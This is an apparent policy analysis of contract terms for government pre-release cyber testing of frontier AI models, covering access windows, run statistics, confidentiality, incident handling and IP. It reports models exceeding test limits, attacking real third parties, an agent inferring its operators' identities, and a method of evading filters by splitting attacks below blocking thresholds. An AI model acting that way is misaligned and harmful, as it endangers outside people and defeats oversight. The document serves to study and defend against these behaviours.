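Engineering help is easier to overlook. To attack a network, a model needs software, called a scaffold, that passes its commands to the machines and returns their replies. For their work on the simulated treatment plant, PNNL's researchers built a scaffold with ready-made tools for common actions, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. One tool, for getting round a Windows security feature, sometimes failed, and during one run Claude detected the failure and used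 a different technique. A less capable model might have stopped there, and the researchers could have blamed it for a fault in their own tool.

The developer's engineers know which formats for tools and instructions work best with their model. The annex should name one of them as a contact and set a time for replies, perhaps one working day. That engineer should help fit the scaffold to the model but take no part in scoring the runs. Without this help, a laboratory that reports that the model failed a task cannot easily rule out that it connected the model badly.

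### The access procedure in the June order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to set up the classified cyber benchmark and the voluntary access scheme for covered frontier models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and others. The developer may then give the government access under terms that protect its secrets, and the two sides jointly choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the final order gave the commerce secretary a consulting role that was missing from the May draft. That role covers the design of the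 process and the framework, but the secretary is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult before designating a model.

The signed order allows up to 30 days of access, down from up to 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the cut as a compromise between officials worried about security and those who feared slowing American companies.

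Under the executive order's text, which the White House published, government access lasts up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Other accounts describe the release differently. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* puts the government's preview before release to the public. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), puts the 30 days "before deployment". In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write of access before the developer releases the model "more broadly", which they explain as a release to trusted partners.

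The difference can be months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and still had not released it more widely when CSIS wrote in June. If the order had been in force, the government's 30 days would have fallen in March and early April, before any partner had the model. If the 30 days came before public release instead, dozens of companies could have had the model for months before the government got it.

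The order leaves much for the parties to settle. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer only two. The period counts back from the planned release, so the agreement should extend access if the release is delayed. The 30 days apply to models that the NSA's director has already designated. Any access needed to make that decision presumably comes earlier, but outsiders cannot be sure because the framework is unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists even the range of models the framework covers among the unknowns. The order also does not specify the version to be tested, the state of its safeguards or the depth of access. Because the order refers to access for "the Federal Government", a national laboratory run by a contractor should get written confirmation that it qualifies.

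### Access windows in practice

Few developers or evaluators publish the length of their access windows. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that pre-release access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had exceeded this. The American order provides for at most 30 calendar days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, or about the European code's usual minimum.

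Sometimes the evaluators get the model late or not at all. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a detailed safety report, and the parliamentarians complained that it had not made clear whether UK AISI took part in the testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. That did not settle the matter, because UK AISI could have tested the model after its release. The parties can avoid this kind of argument by agreeing in advance that either may publish the date on which access began.

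Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in September 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI the model before release, the first time it had left the institute out. The company was apparently complying with a White House request that has since been withdrawn. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House wanted American officials to test new models first, so that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. An access clause probably could not have prevented this exclusion, but it could have required the developer to tell the institute promptly and offer a new date.

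### The argument over length

Developers have good reasons to want a short testing period. Every week of delay costs sales and gives competitors time to catch up. Their own engineers have to support the test during the busiest part of a launch, and the risk of a leak grows the longer outsiders have access. A long test may also end with a report on a version the developer has already replaced.

Another argument for short windows is that delay could put the public at risk. Under the June order, trusted partners wait for the model until the government's access ends, and some of them want it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If another developer's model with similar abilities is already in use, or an attacker has one, 60 more days of testing could leave hospitals and water utilities exposed for that much longer.

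Evaluators reply that a short test finds only obvious problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build a custom scaffold or repeat tests that went wrong. Greater access of other kinds only partly makes up for the lack of time. A laboratory with five days will hardly have time to read the developer's internal reports, let alone use them.

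Both sides have a point, because the time needed depends on the test. A laboratory that has already built its simulation and scaffold for one model can test the next much faster, so a developer could reasonably insist on shorter windows after the first. The time needed also depends on the result. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's model broke into UK AISI's most difficult simulated network in all 12 runs. After a success like that, evaluators need little further testing to establish the danger. When a model fails, they need time to find out whether it was incapable, unlucky or badly connected.

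### What repetition buys

The part of that uncertainty due to bad luck is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's true chance of taking over the plant in one run is *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a string of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten of its test runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 26%. That result therefore doesn't rule out a model that would succeed one time in four. The upper bound falls to 9.5% after thirty failures in thirty runs and to 3% after a hundred in a hundred. If the model instead succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 78%.

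A laboratory that runs a test too few times could miss what a model can do. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 30% of UK AISI's runs on Cooling Tower. If that was its true success rate, a laboratory that ran the test just three times would have seen only failures about a third of the time. With ten runs, that chance falls to about 3%.

Even a low success rate may not be reassuring, because attackers can try again. At 3% per attempt, they have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts. But each failed attempt against a real plant might alert someone. UK AISI's earlier simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the water-plant laboratory should record which runs would have been noticed.

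The formula accounts only for chance. If a fault in the scaffold makes every attack fail, a hundred runs will produce a hundred failures and a misleadingly low upper bound. Varying the starting point and the instructions helps. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence of how skilled it was with industrial equipment. Some of the water-plant runs should therefore begin inside the control network, and the laboratory should report them separately, with an upper bound calculated from that smaller number of runs.

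Before testing, the evaluators should also decide what counts as success and how to treat a run that breaks down. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models succeeded in every "completed" run. Counting only completed runs is sensible as long as any incomplete runs stopped for reasons unrelated to how the model was performing.

### Thirty days at the water plant

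The calendar below assumes that the laboratory has one simulated plant, gives each run at most six hours and needs two hours to reset the equipment. If the runs are automated, the laboratory can do three a day, including weekends. Day 30 is the last day before the developer gives the model to trusted partners.

| Days | What the laboratory does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Checks the version and safeguards, and runs short tasks that it can repeat later to detect unannounced changes | Supplies the model with and without safeguards, and its visible reasoning |
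| 3–7 | Fits the scaffold and practises on a different simulated network | Answers technical questions within one working day |
| 8 | Fixes the instructions, token allowance and definition of success | Confirms that the evaluators' copy will not change |
| 9–18 | Does 30 runs without safeguards | Keeps the service available day and night |
| 19–22 | Does 12 runs with the customer's safeguards | Supplies the filters' responses, and discloses any newer version by day 22 |
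| 23–25 | Uses 9 spare runs to replace broken ones or test a newer version | Supplies that version in the same form |
| 26–28 | Reads the logs and checks apparent successes and failures | Corrects factual errors about the model |
| 29–30 | Briefs the developer and the responsible agency | Decides whether to go ahead with the release |

The plan's 51 runs, at 100 million tokens each, would use about 5 billion tokens, and the developer should agree to this before day 1. If the model fails all 30 main runs, the upper bound on its success rate without safeguards is 9.5%. If it fails all 12 runs with safeguards, the upper bound with safeguards is 22%. In those 12 runs, the evaluators' skill at getting round the filters matters more than the number of runs.

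Nine spare runs are enough for a rough check of a late version. If that version succeeded in 30% of runs, as the newer Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, nine runs would miss the change only about 4% of the time, but they would probably miss a rise from 2% to 5%.

With a week of access, the laboratory might spend one day on checks, two on the scaffold, three on runs and one on the results. That allows nine runs and an upper bound of 28%, and leaves no time to test the safeguards or a newer version. A hundred runs would take 34 days on this equipment, not counting the time to read the logs. A second simulated plant would halve that time. Copying the software is fairly cheap, but buying the physical controllers is not, and a developer that wants a shorter window might offer to pay for them.

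## Protecting the model, the test questions and the systems around them

During the water-plant test, the laboratory would use a model that no customer has seen, and the developer's computers would process weeks of messages describing a network that the laboratory keeps secret. Carelessness by either party could expose what the other needs to protect.

### What each side stands to lose

The model's weights are the developer's most valuable secret. A thief who copied them could run the model indefinitely without its safeguards, and the developer could not recover the copy. But evaluators rarely hold the weights, so a leak is more likely to involve the test logs, or the news that an unreleased model can do something competitors' models cannot. The log of a long test contains thousands of examples of the model working through hard problems, which a competitor could use to train a model. If the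 safeguards were off during the test, the log may also contain working attacks.

The laboratory's test questions could end up in training data even if nobody intends to cheat. If the developer's systems routinely feed logs into training, its next model may have been trained on the plant's layout, and the laboratory will have to build a new simulation before it can trust another result.

Information about real attackers is harder to replace. UK AISI has described being able to use national security information in tests as a special advantage of state evaluators. But if a scenario based on a foreign group's recent methods leaked, the group could learn which of those methods the government has noticed and change them. The plant operator is in a worse position still, because it cannot easily replace its controllers if the diagrams leak.

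Government staff can misuse information too. CAISI has agreements with five competing developers, and an evaluator who learns how one company's filters work will remember it when testing another's. A clause that limits the information to a single purpose can stop the evaluator from copying or citing it, but it can't realistically stop them from thinking about it.

The model can also discover secrets that nobody meant to give it. UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. When a model runs on the developer's computers, anything it discovers ends up in the developer's logs. The laboratory should therefore clear the test machines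 of staff names, old files and passwords before the first run.

### The consortium contract's confidentiality terms

NIST's consortium contract is again the closest public example of how these agreements might be worded. Articles 3.4, 4.1 and 4.2 protect confidential information that a member provides and marks as proprietary. They make the usual exceptions, such as for information that is already public or that NIST obtains elsewhere without a duty to keep it secret.

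A testing agreement should list categories of information that both sides will protect even when it isn't marked confidential. Marking works for documents, but it works badly for text that a model produces for hours or for an engineer's mention of a weak filter during a call. The developer's list would include the model's outputs, its visible reasoning and the filters' scores. The laboratory's list would include the network layout, the instructions, the scoring rules and the operator's data.

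NIST's contracts differ on whether proprietary information includes information created during the work. The NIST (2018) template for a CRADA with a single partner includes data that the partner creates alone at its own facilities, while the consortium's definition is narrower. This matters because the logs do not exist when the parties sign. Under the 2018 wording, a developer could argue that everything its servers recorded is its own proprietary information, although much of each log consists of replies from the laboratory's network. The agreement should protect each side's secrets wherever they appear, including in the other side's logs, and deal with ownership separately.

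The 2018 definition covers confidential scientific, business and financial information, but it mentions only the partner as the source. Similarly, the CRADA statute forbids disclosure of what the partner supplies but gives no matching protection to what the laboratory supplies. A laboratory that copied this wording would protect the developer well but leave its own test questions unprotected.

The consortium terms allow NIST to share information within the government, where the Trade Secrets Act applies to every federal employee who receives it. CAISI needs that freedom because, according to NIST, evaluators from across the government regularly give it feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts. A developer could accept this and still object to sharing its secrets with an agency that is investigating it or negotiating to buy its products. A list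 of permitted agencies, with notice to the developer before another is added, would address most of that concern.

Contractors are the main gap in protection. The *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence uses for its consortium states that "NIST is not responsible for the conduct of NIST Contractors." An appendix names the contractors, and members can ask for an updated list of their staff. But if a contractor leaked a member's secrets, the member would have to pursue a company with which it may have no agreement. The risk is realistic, since unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a third-party contractor in April 2026, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

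The gap would affect nearly everyone at most national laboratories, because the researchers themselves work for a contractor. The company that runs the laboratory should therefore sign the confidentiality terms in its own name, bind its staff and subcontractors to them, and accept that the developer can enforce them against it directly.

Parties to another NIST consortium avoid all this by agreeing not to exchange proprietary information. That would suit a test that uses published questions on a product already on sale, but not this one. NIST is also changing the AI consortium's terms and says existing members must sign an amendment, so a drafter should check the current text before borrowing from the 2023 version.

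### Where the model runs

The choice of computer protects secrets more than most of the contract's wording does, because people cannot leak information they never see. The table compares four settings and gives rough time estimates for a developer and a laboratory that have not worked together before.

| Setting | Who sees prompts and outputs | Who holds the weights | Time to arrange | Fidelity |
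|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The laboratory, and the developer unless it agrees not to look | The developer | Days | Closest to the real product, but the laboratory may hold back its most sensitive material |
| Government cloud | The laboratory, and possibly the cloud company's administrators | The developer, plus a copy in the government's account | Weeks | Good, if the developer also copies its filters and settings |
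| Classified facility | Cleared staff who need to know | The developer, plus a copy inside the facility | Months | Best for information about real attackers, though limited hardware may reduce the number of runs |
| Privacy-preserving set-up | Ideally, each side sees only its own material and the agreed results | The developer, possibly with an encrypted copy on protected hardware | Months | Good for fixed questions, doubtful for long attacks |

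Testing on the developer's servers is the quickest option and leaves the least doubt about which model the laboratory is testing. But the laboratory has to rely on the developer's promise about the logs, which it cannot easily check. It can limit the damage from a leak by changing the names and addresses in the simulated network, and by keeping a second layout for a few runs at the end. If the first layout leaks, the laboratory can still use the second to check whether a later model has memorised the test.

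If the laboratory tests the model in a government cloud, usually a part of a commercial cloud reserved for public agencies, the laboratory controls the logs. But the developer has to send its weights outside its own systems, which it may well refuse to do for an unreleased model. Each late correction to the model also means another transfer.

Testing in a classified facility, which CAISI's newer agreements allow, lets evaluators use what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. But the work is slow and awkward, because security officers have to review records before releasing them and an engineer without a clearance cannot come in to repair the scaffold. The developer might also receive a finding that it is not allowed to share with the people who could fix the fault. A sensible compromise is to run most of the test elsewhere and use the facility only for attacks based on secret intelligence.

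CAISI is researching the privacy-preserving option with OpenMined. According to NIST, the work uses OpenMined's software, PySyft. In its basic form, PySyft lets a researcher send code to the holder of private data, who inspects the code, runs it and returns only the results that both have agreed to share.

When the model and the questions are both secret, the parties need a tool such as a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts its working memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Both sides check the program, the developer loads the model, the evaluators load the questions, and both sides receive the score. This could work well for a thousand fixed questions about industrial equipment. The water-plant test is harder because the model has to exchange commands with physical controllers, which cannot be put inside an enclave. The evaluators also need to read the log to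 learn why a run failed, but the set-up would hide it from them.

With a 30-day window, the laboratory should use the developer's servers, alter the layout and negotiate hard over the logs.

### Keeping logs and choosing who may read them

Security specialists generally want sensitive records deleted early, while investigators want them kept. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports keeping them. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. In these it found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others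 of similar severity. If the company had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would probably never have learned of the January case or been able to tell the victim.

For the water plant, the laboratory could keep one complete, encrypted log that only a few named people can open. The developer could keep its own sealed copy for a year, stored separately from customers' records and inaccessible to its training systems. Both sides would delete their working copies, including backups, after 90 days and confirm the deletion in writing. An incident would suspend all deletion. A federal agency has to qualify any promise to delete, because the Federal Records Act restricts what it may destroy, even if it has agreed otherwise with a company.

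The log should include traffic on the simulated network as well as the model's text. A transcript records what the model tried to do and what its tools returned, but only a recording of the network traffic reliably shows where the commands went.

Most people on this test would not need a security clearance, because the operator's diagrams are sensitive but probably unclassified. If some runs will use classified intelligence, the developer should put forward an engineer for clearance early, since the government's background investigation can take months. The developer may have few candidates, because foreign citizens generally cannot get a clearance. A clearance shows that the government trusts someone with classified information, but it doesn't protect the developer's own secrets, so the developer will still want a list of everyone who can use the model without its filters.

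### Models that acted outside the test

The attempt to put malicious code into a real software project, mentioned earlier, was part of a larger incident at UK AISI in July 2026. The institute was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with 122 runs across seven models. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

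Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 in which the institute tested Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on someone's vigilance.

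The institute had deliberately left the internet connection open, so no model broke out of its sandbox. It had not told the models what they must not do online, and errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. The activity began on July 25. On July 28 the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the exercise itself.

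Clearer instructions might have helped, but they would not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. UK AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

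The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming them, it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs exercises, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most testing resumed around the start of October, about two months after the incident.

Other testers had similar problems. All four cases that Anthropic found in its records came from exercises built by one outside partner. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Models that OpenAI was testing also accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency. A contract that merely forbids internet access would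 have prevented the UK AISI incident, because UK AISI opened the connection on purpose, but not necessarily the Anthropic cases, because the partner opened it by accident.

### Internet access and supervision

In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published voluntary advice on incidents of this kind, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They recommend limiting an agent to a strict list of permitted addresses where possible and sending its traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

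The water-plant agreement could put only the address of the developer's model service on the list and let only the scaffold reach it. The simulated plant would have no outside connection, and staff would load any tools and manuals beforehand. This makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can search the web during an attack. That seems acceptable when the laboratory wants to know whether the model can operate industrial equipment, and the laboratory can test the value of a particular document by adding it.

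Someone who did not build the network should try to reach the internet from inside it before day 1 and again after each change. They should check the controllers especially carefully, because manufacturers often provide remote maintenance links. The laboratory should also remove real addresses and passwords from the operator's diagrams, so that a model that did get out could not use them to reach the real plant.

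Automated tests are scheduled day and night, so the agreement needs an automatic cut-off and a person on call who can trigger it without the developer's permission. The developer should also be able to stop its model, and testing should resume only when both parties agree. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to use short-lived credentials they can revoke quickly. If the model controls physical equipment, the rehearsal should include that equipment. Cutting off a model halfway through a command could leave a pump running against a closed valve, so the cut-off has to return the equipment to a safe state.

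### Notification

The agreement first has to define an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA count as incidents significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breach the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. Implicit limits are worth including because UK AISI had given its agents no express rule against deceiving strangers, so a definition confined to written rules could have excluded the worst conduct in the exercise. An attack on the simulated plant would not count, because the laboratory asked for it. The agencies also define near-misses, such as when a model finds an open connection but does not use it, and the parties should report these to each other as well.

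If the agreement makes everything about the model's behaviour confidential, the laboratory might need the developer's consent to warn someone whose computer the model had broken into. The developer could have commercial reasons to delay, particularly in the week before a launch. The agreement should give the laboratory an express right to warn anyone affected without waiting for approval, and to tell them enough to repair the damage. The warning can usually leave out the model's name and the test questions.

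UK AISI's response suggests reasonable deadlines. It published its report on August 4, a week after the discovery, and by then had notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted others affected. For the water plant, the parties should aim to act faster, perhaps allowing one hour to tell each other and one day to tell the authorities and any victim they can identify.

They should also decide what happens to the access window if testing is suspended. A suspension as long as UK AISI's would last at least twice as long as the 30-day window. The developer is unlikely to delay its release for a suspension, but it could agree to let the laboratory finish the test on the same version afterwards.

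### Who pays for the damage

Neither the laboratory nor the developer can authorise an attack on a third party's computer, so the victim may have a claim against either. Suing the government is difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for the negligence of federal employees but not of contractors, and it excludes injuries suffered abroad, where many software maintainers live. It also bars claims over policy judgments, and the government might argue that allowing internet access was one. At a contractor-run laboratory, the victim would sue the contractor. The Energy Department normally reimburses the contractor unless the contractor's managers were guilty of serious misconduct.

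Article 7.2 of the consortium contract requires the member to indemnify the government, which means covering losses the government suffers. Members may not mind this when they are contributing to shared guidelines. But in a test of an unfiltered model, a broad indemnity could make the developer pay for losses caused by the laboratory leaving a connection open. It would also give the laboratory less reason to check the connection, which only the laboratory can do.

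The developer should narrow its own promise rather than ask for the same one in return, since an agency generally cannot give one without a limit. The developer could agree to cover losses caused by something under its control, such as supplying the wrong version of the model or failing to cut it off when asked, and exclude those caused by the laboratory's network, instructions or supervision. For harm that neither side could have prevented, the parties could cap the developer's share and require it to carry insurance up to that amount.

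## Deciding who owns and may use what the testing produces

A month of attacks on the simulated water plant will produce thousands of pages of transcripts, several programs, a set of scores and perhaps an invention. Patent and copyright law cover only some of this, so the agreement has to settle who owns and may use the rest.

### What a test produces

| Product | Example from the water plant | Rights that can attach |
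|---|---|---|
| Invention | A device that blocks dangerous combinations of pump commands | Patent, or trade secret until someone files for one |
| Software | The scaffold and the scoring program | Copyright, unless federal employees wrote it; trade secret in the source code |
| Test set | The network layout, instructions and definition of success | Copyright in what people wrote; trade secret while its holder keeps it confidential |
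| Transcripts | Weeks of commands, replies and visible reasoning | Copyright in the laboratory's instructions, but probably not in the model's text; trade secret |
| Scores | Four successes in 30 runs | No patent or copyright, because these are facts; trade secret until publication |
| Method of drawing out abilities | A sequence of requests that gets the model past a refusal | Usually trade secret only |

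Copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court held in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), so neither side can claim it in the model's output, which makes up most of a test transcript. Within the United States, copyright also does not cover work by federal employees. NIST's 2018 template applies that exclusion to data that its staff prepare jointly with a partner's staff, so a developer whose engineer helps CAISI write a test question gets no US copyright in the question. Most national laboratories are run by contractors, whose employees are not federal employees, so those laboratories can claim copyright in what their staff write.

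Patents are poorly suited to many tests. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in Alice v. CLS Bank, courts have often rejected patents on abstract ideas carried out on a computer, and a new way of calculating a score may count as an abstract idea. A patent also requires its owner to publish the invention, which is a problem if the test works only while it is secret.

For most of these products, then, control depends on who holds the files and what the contract lets them do. Practice varies, as test sets show. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks from a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST is keeping other material to itself, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that will grade models on exclusive data.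 Publishing a test lets other people check and reuse it, but it also lets developers train on the questions.

### Inventions under the statute

According to NIST, each party to a CRADA may take title to what its own employees create. If the developer's engineer invents something alone, the developer keeps it, but the government normally receives a free, irrevocable licence to use it for research or other government purposes. If an engineer invents a better filter during the testing to fix a weakness that the test revealed, the government may gain permanent rights in part of the company's product. The research plan should therefore state that the developer's ordinary product work is not part of the joint research.

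Under the text on govinfo, the developer gets an option on an exclusive licence to anything laboratory staff invent, alone or with the developer's engineers, in a field that the parties negotiate beforehand. The government keeps a free worldwide licence for itself and anyone acting on its behalf. In exceptional circumstances, it can make the developer license the invention to someone else, for instance if the developer is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need. But the developer can appeal and then go to court, so this power would rarely help during the life of one model.

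The option also takes time. NIST's 2018 template gives the partner three months to take it up after hearing that someone intends to file for a patent, then six months to negotiate, which the parties can extend by another three. Other companies could wait a year to learn whether they can get a licence. That delay may be tolerable for a new alloy, but a method of testing AI models could be out of date by then.

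Sometimes the option also goes to the wrong company. The natural licensee for a device that blocks dangerous pump commands is a manufacturer of industrial controllers, which might want exclusive rights before paying to certify and build it. But the statute gives the option to the AI developer, because the developer signed the agreement. If the parties limit the developer's option to the field of AI models and services, the laboratory can still offer the manufacturer an exclusive licence for controllers.

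### Laboratories that contractors run

At most of the national laboratories, the contractor can own patents itself. DOE (2016), the Energy Department's order on CRADAs, includes a model agreement that gives the contractor and the developer the first option to own inventions made by their own employees. If either declines or fails to file in time, the other may take title, and the department can claim any invention neither wants. The government gets its licence in every case.

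The statute limits how a contractor may use the royalties, which go mainly to inventors and further research. Even so, a laboratory that owns a patent on a test has a financial interest in the test becoming standard, and it should disclose that interest when it recommends the test to CAISI.

The department's model agreement states that the work will create no computer software. That would be untrue here, because the water-plant test needs a scaffold and a scoring program. The department has an alternative clause for work that does create software. Under it, each party can claim copyright in its own programs but must deposit them with the department's software centre. The parties can mark the source code as protected for up to five years, and the laboratory should do so because the code contains the scoring rules. The government may use the programs but may not distribute them to the public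 unless their owner abandons them.

The definition of an invention can also give the government rights that a developer didn't expect. NIST's 2018 template covers only inventions conceived under the agreement. The Energy Department's version adds those "first actually reduced to practice" in the work, meaning made to function for the first time. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026), from the department's only laboratory with a federal workforce, has the same wording. Under this wording, if an engineer thought of a new monitoring technique last winter and first gets it working on the laboratory's pumps, the government gets a licence to it. The developer can avoid this by getting such ideas working before the joint work begins, or by keeping them out of it.

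### The consortium's alternative

Under article 5.1 of NIST's consortium contract, the parties put their inventions in the public domain and decline the licensing option. The size of the group probably explains much of this. It began with more than 280 organisations, according to NIST, and the statute requires a laboratory with several partners to offer them rights that together amount to an exclusive licence. Members would be unlikely to want a patent divided that way among so many. NIST uses a very similar clause in a cybersecurity agreement, whose parties also give up copyright in anything they write for the project.

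These terms suit research on measurement, because a test is more useful when everyone can run it. But the consortium does not test its members' products. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the only public statement members may make about the consortium includes this disclaimer. A member loses little by giving away an improvement to a shared guideline, but a developer could lose much more by giving away everything its engineers invented while helping to attack its own unreleased model.

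A testing agreement could apply the public-domain clause to measurement methods and let the statute govern other inventions. At a contractor-run laboratory, the Energy Department's contracting officer would have to approve the change, with the agreement of the department's patent lawyers.

### Whether the developer may train on the test

The standard terms would let the developer train its next model on data from the test. Under NIST's 2018 template, the two sides exchange all data first produced in the work, and each may use it for its own purposes. The Energy Department's model agreement likewise lets the parties use new information freely unless someone marks it as protected, and even then the restriction is on disclosure. A developer that trained its own model on a marked transcript could argue that it had not disclosed the transcript to anyone.

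The water-plant agreement should therefore forbid the developer from training on the instructions, the transcripts, the scores or anything derived from them. If the ban didn't cover derived material, the developer could have another model paraphrase the transcripts and train on the paraphrase.

The developer has a fair objection to this. If the evaluators find a way past the safeguards, a common fix is to train the model on examples of the attack. But a model trained on the laboratory's own examples may learn to refuse those and little else, and it would then look safer in the next test than it is. The laboratory could instead write new examples that show the same weakness on a different plant, give those to the developer for training, and keep the originals to check the repair. This can wait until the access window has closed.

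To check whether the developer has kept its promise not to train on the test, the laboratory might give a few pumps in the test invented names that appear nowhere else, then see whether a later model can supply them unprompted. If it can, it was almost certainly trained on the test, but a failure to supply the names doesn't rule that out.

### Whether the laboratory may test a competitor's model the same way

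Evaluators will want to reuse their methods, because two models' scores are hard to compare unless the tests were the same. A developer may resent lending its engineers to build a test that the laboratory then runs on competitors' models, though the developer will also benefit from methods those competitors helped build. The standard data terms favour the laboratory on this point, because they let it, as well as the developer, use the results for its own purposes.

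An exclusive licence held by one developer could restrict the laboratory's use of a patented method to test a competitor's model. The government's own licence covers work "by or on behalf of the Government", so the laboratory could safely use the method in a test for CAISI. But if the competitor paid for the test through a Strategic Partnership Project, a court might find that the laboratory was working for the competitor rather than the government.

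Methods are also hard to separate from the secrets used to devise them. Suppose the evaluators get past a filter by splitting an attack into steps that each score just below the filter's blocking threshold. They should be free to split attacks into small steps when testing any model, but the exact threshold is the developer's secret, and they should not use it when testing a competitor's model. The agreement could let the laboratory reuse any method once it has removed such details, and give the developer a week to point out any that remain.

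### Government models and reverse engineering

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Developers' standard terms commonly forbid customers from building competing models this way. A testing agreement should override the standard terms, but doing so may also remove this prohibition. The laboratory could then argue that training a government model is one of its "own purposes". Developers are unlikely to accept this knowingly, especially for transcripts that include visible reasoning.

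A complete ban would be wasteful, though, because transcripts of 51 attacks on a water plant are excellent material for training a program that warns operators when an AI agent is attacking their plant. The agreement could let the laboratory train programs that only detect or score attacks, and forbid it to train any model that writes text or code.

Article 5.3 of the consortium contract bans reverse engineering, which usually means taking a product apart to learn how it works. The same ban could cause trouble in an agreement to test a model, because much of an evaluator's job resembles reverse engineering. Evaluators probe a filter until they know what it blocks, and they may look inside the model for signs that it is hiding an ability. A developer that disliked the results could accuse them of breaking the contract. The water-plant agreement should permit every technique in the research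 plan and limit the ban to reconstructing the model's weights, design or training data, or building a copy from its outputs.

### A new measurement at the water plant

Suppose the model fails all 30 of its main runs, and the laboratory's staff want to know how close it came. They devise a measurement that works even when an attack fails. After each command, the scaffold prompts the model to predict the water level in the main tank one minute later. The average error indicates how well the model understands the plant. But the prompt may change what the model does next, so one of the developer's engineers suggests giving it to a copy of the model, leaving the original unaffected.

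Under American patent law, anyone who contributed significantly to the idea is an inventor. If the patent application covers the use of a copy, the engineer is probably a joint inventor. An engineer who only wrote code to the laboratory's design would not be.

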